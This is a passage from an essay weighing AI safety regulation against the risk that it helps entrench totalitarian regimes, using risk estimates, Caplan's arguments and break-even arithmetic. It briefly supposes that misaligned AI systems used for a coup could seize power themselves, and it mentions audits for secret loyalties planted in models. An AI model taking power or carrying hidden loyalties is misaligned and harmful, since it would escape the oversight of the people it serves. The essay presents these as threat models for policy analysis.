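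The probabilities are also guesses. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecaster with a strong record put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. If the risk is 0.38%, no rule can cut it by a full percentage point, and rules that eliminated it would break even only if people reversed 88% of the resulting regimes.

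Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers should state the moral and empirical assumptions behind such analyses and make the judgements more democratic. Caplan similarly defends putting numbers on risks because people can then see what they disagree about. Both points seem right, but a legislator who accepts them still won't know whether r is 50% or 90%, and the decision may depend on it.

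The formula also treats the two risks as separate. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are bad at foreseeing disasters because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If one regime in ten blundered into extinction, the loss in the nine-in-ten case would rise from 0.32 to about 0.69 points, and people would have to reverse about 79% of the surviving regimes for the rules to break even. Caplan adds that such regimes can be better than others at handling a danger once they take it seriously, so the figure could also be lower.

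A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the two risks are more directly connected, because someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it to do so and can't easily have people supervising it at the same time. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. On this view, rules that made a coup easier would also raise the risk advocates most want to reduce.

Lock-in is most plausible if AI reliably obeys its owners, while the danger from misaligned AI is greatest if it doesn't. So if AI turns out to be easy to control, the rules reduce the risk of extinction by less, and the people who own the AI become the main danger. The four points and the one point may therefore describe two different futures, and adding them together hides this. An engineered pandemic is an exception, since it could cause extinction whether or not AI obeys.

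### Could a regime be worse than extinction?

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a lasting regime can be worse than extinction. Caplan ends his chapter by suggesting that "an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and quotes the torturer in *1984*, who promises a world of ever more pain. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also allows that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.

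Most people who have lived under terrible regimes wanted to survive them, which seems to count against this view. But many of them could hope that the regime would end or that their children would escape it, and a permanent regime would take that hope away.

Caplan also suggests that drugs or genetic engineering might one day make a population so docile that its rulers would hardly need violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Whether that future loses 80% of its value or 20% depends on how much freedom and variety matter when nobody misses them. At 20%, the rules in the example would be worthwhile even if every regime were permanent, because the loss would be 0.8 points.

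If a lasting regime were ten times as bad as extinction, people would have to reverse 97.5% of such regimes for the rules to do as much good as harm. A critic who thinks a lasting regime is that bad has a coherent reason to reject even rules that work. But that critic should worry just as much about regimes that could arise without any safety rules, since the coups Davidson and colleagues describe don't require a licensing agency.

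### Rules that lower both risks

Some rules avoid the trade-off the example assumes between preventing extinction and preventing concentrated power. A rule that lowers both risks is worth having at any value of r. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists defences against an AI-enabled coup, including audits that search models for secret loyalties, protection against tampering with training data, and limits on surveillance. If Congress required it, an outside verifier of the kind the FRONTIER Act would license could look for secret loyalties while checking for dangerous abilities. Good security for model weights would hinder both terrorists and a general planning a coup.

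Restricted access, as with Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to defend this way. One situation that Davidson and colleagues fear is sole access to a model that is very good at hacking, and they recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Regulators could follow that advice and still keep the number of holders small by giving the strongest models only to institutions that would have to resist a coup, such as courts, legislatures and rival agencies. By the earlier formula for misuse, with the same 0.1% chance for each holder, going from five holders to 17 would raise the yearly risk of an attack only to 1.7%, a small fraction of the risk from a thousand.
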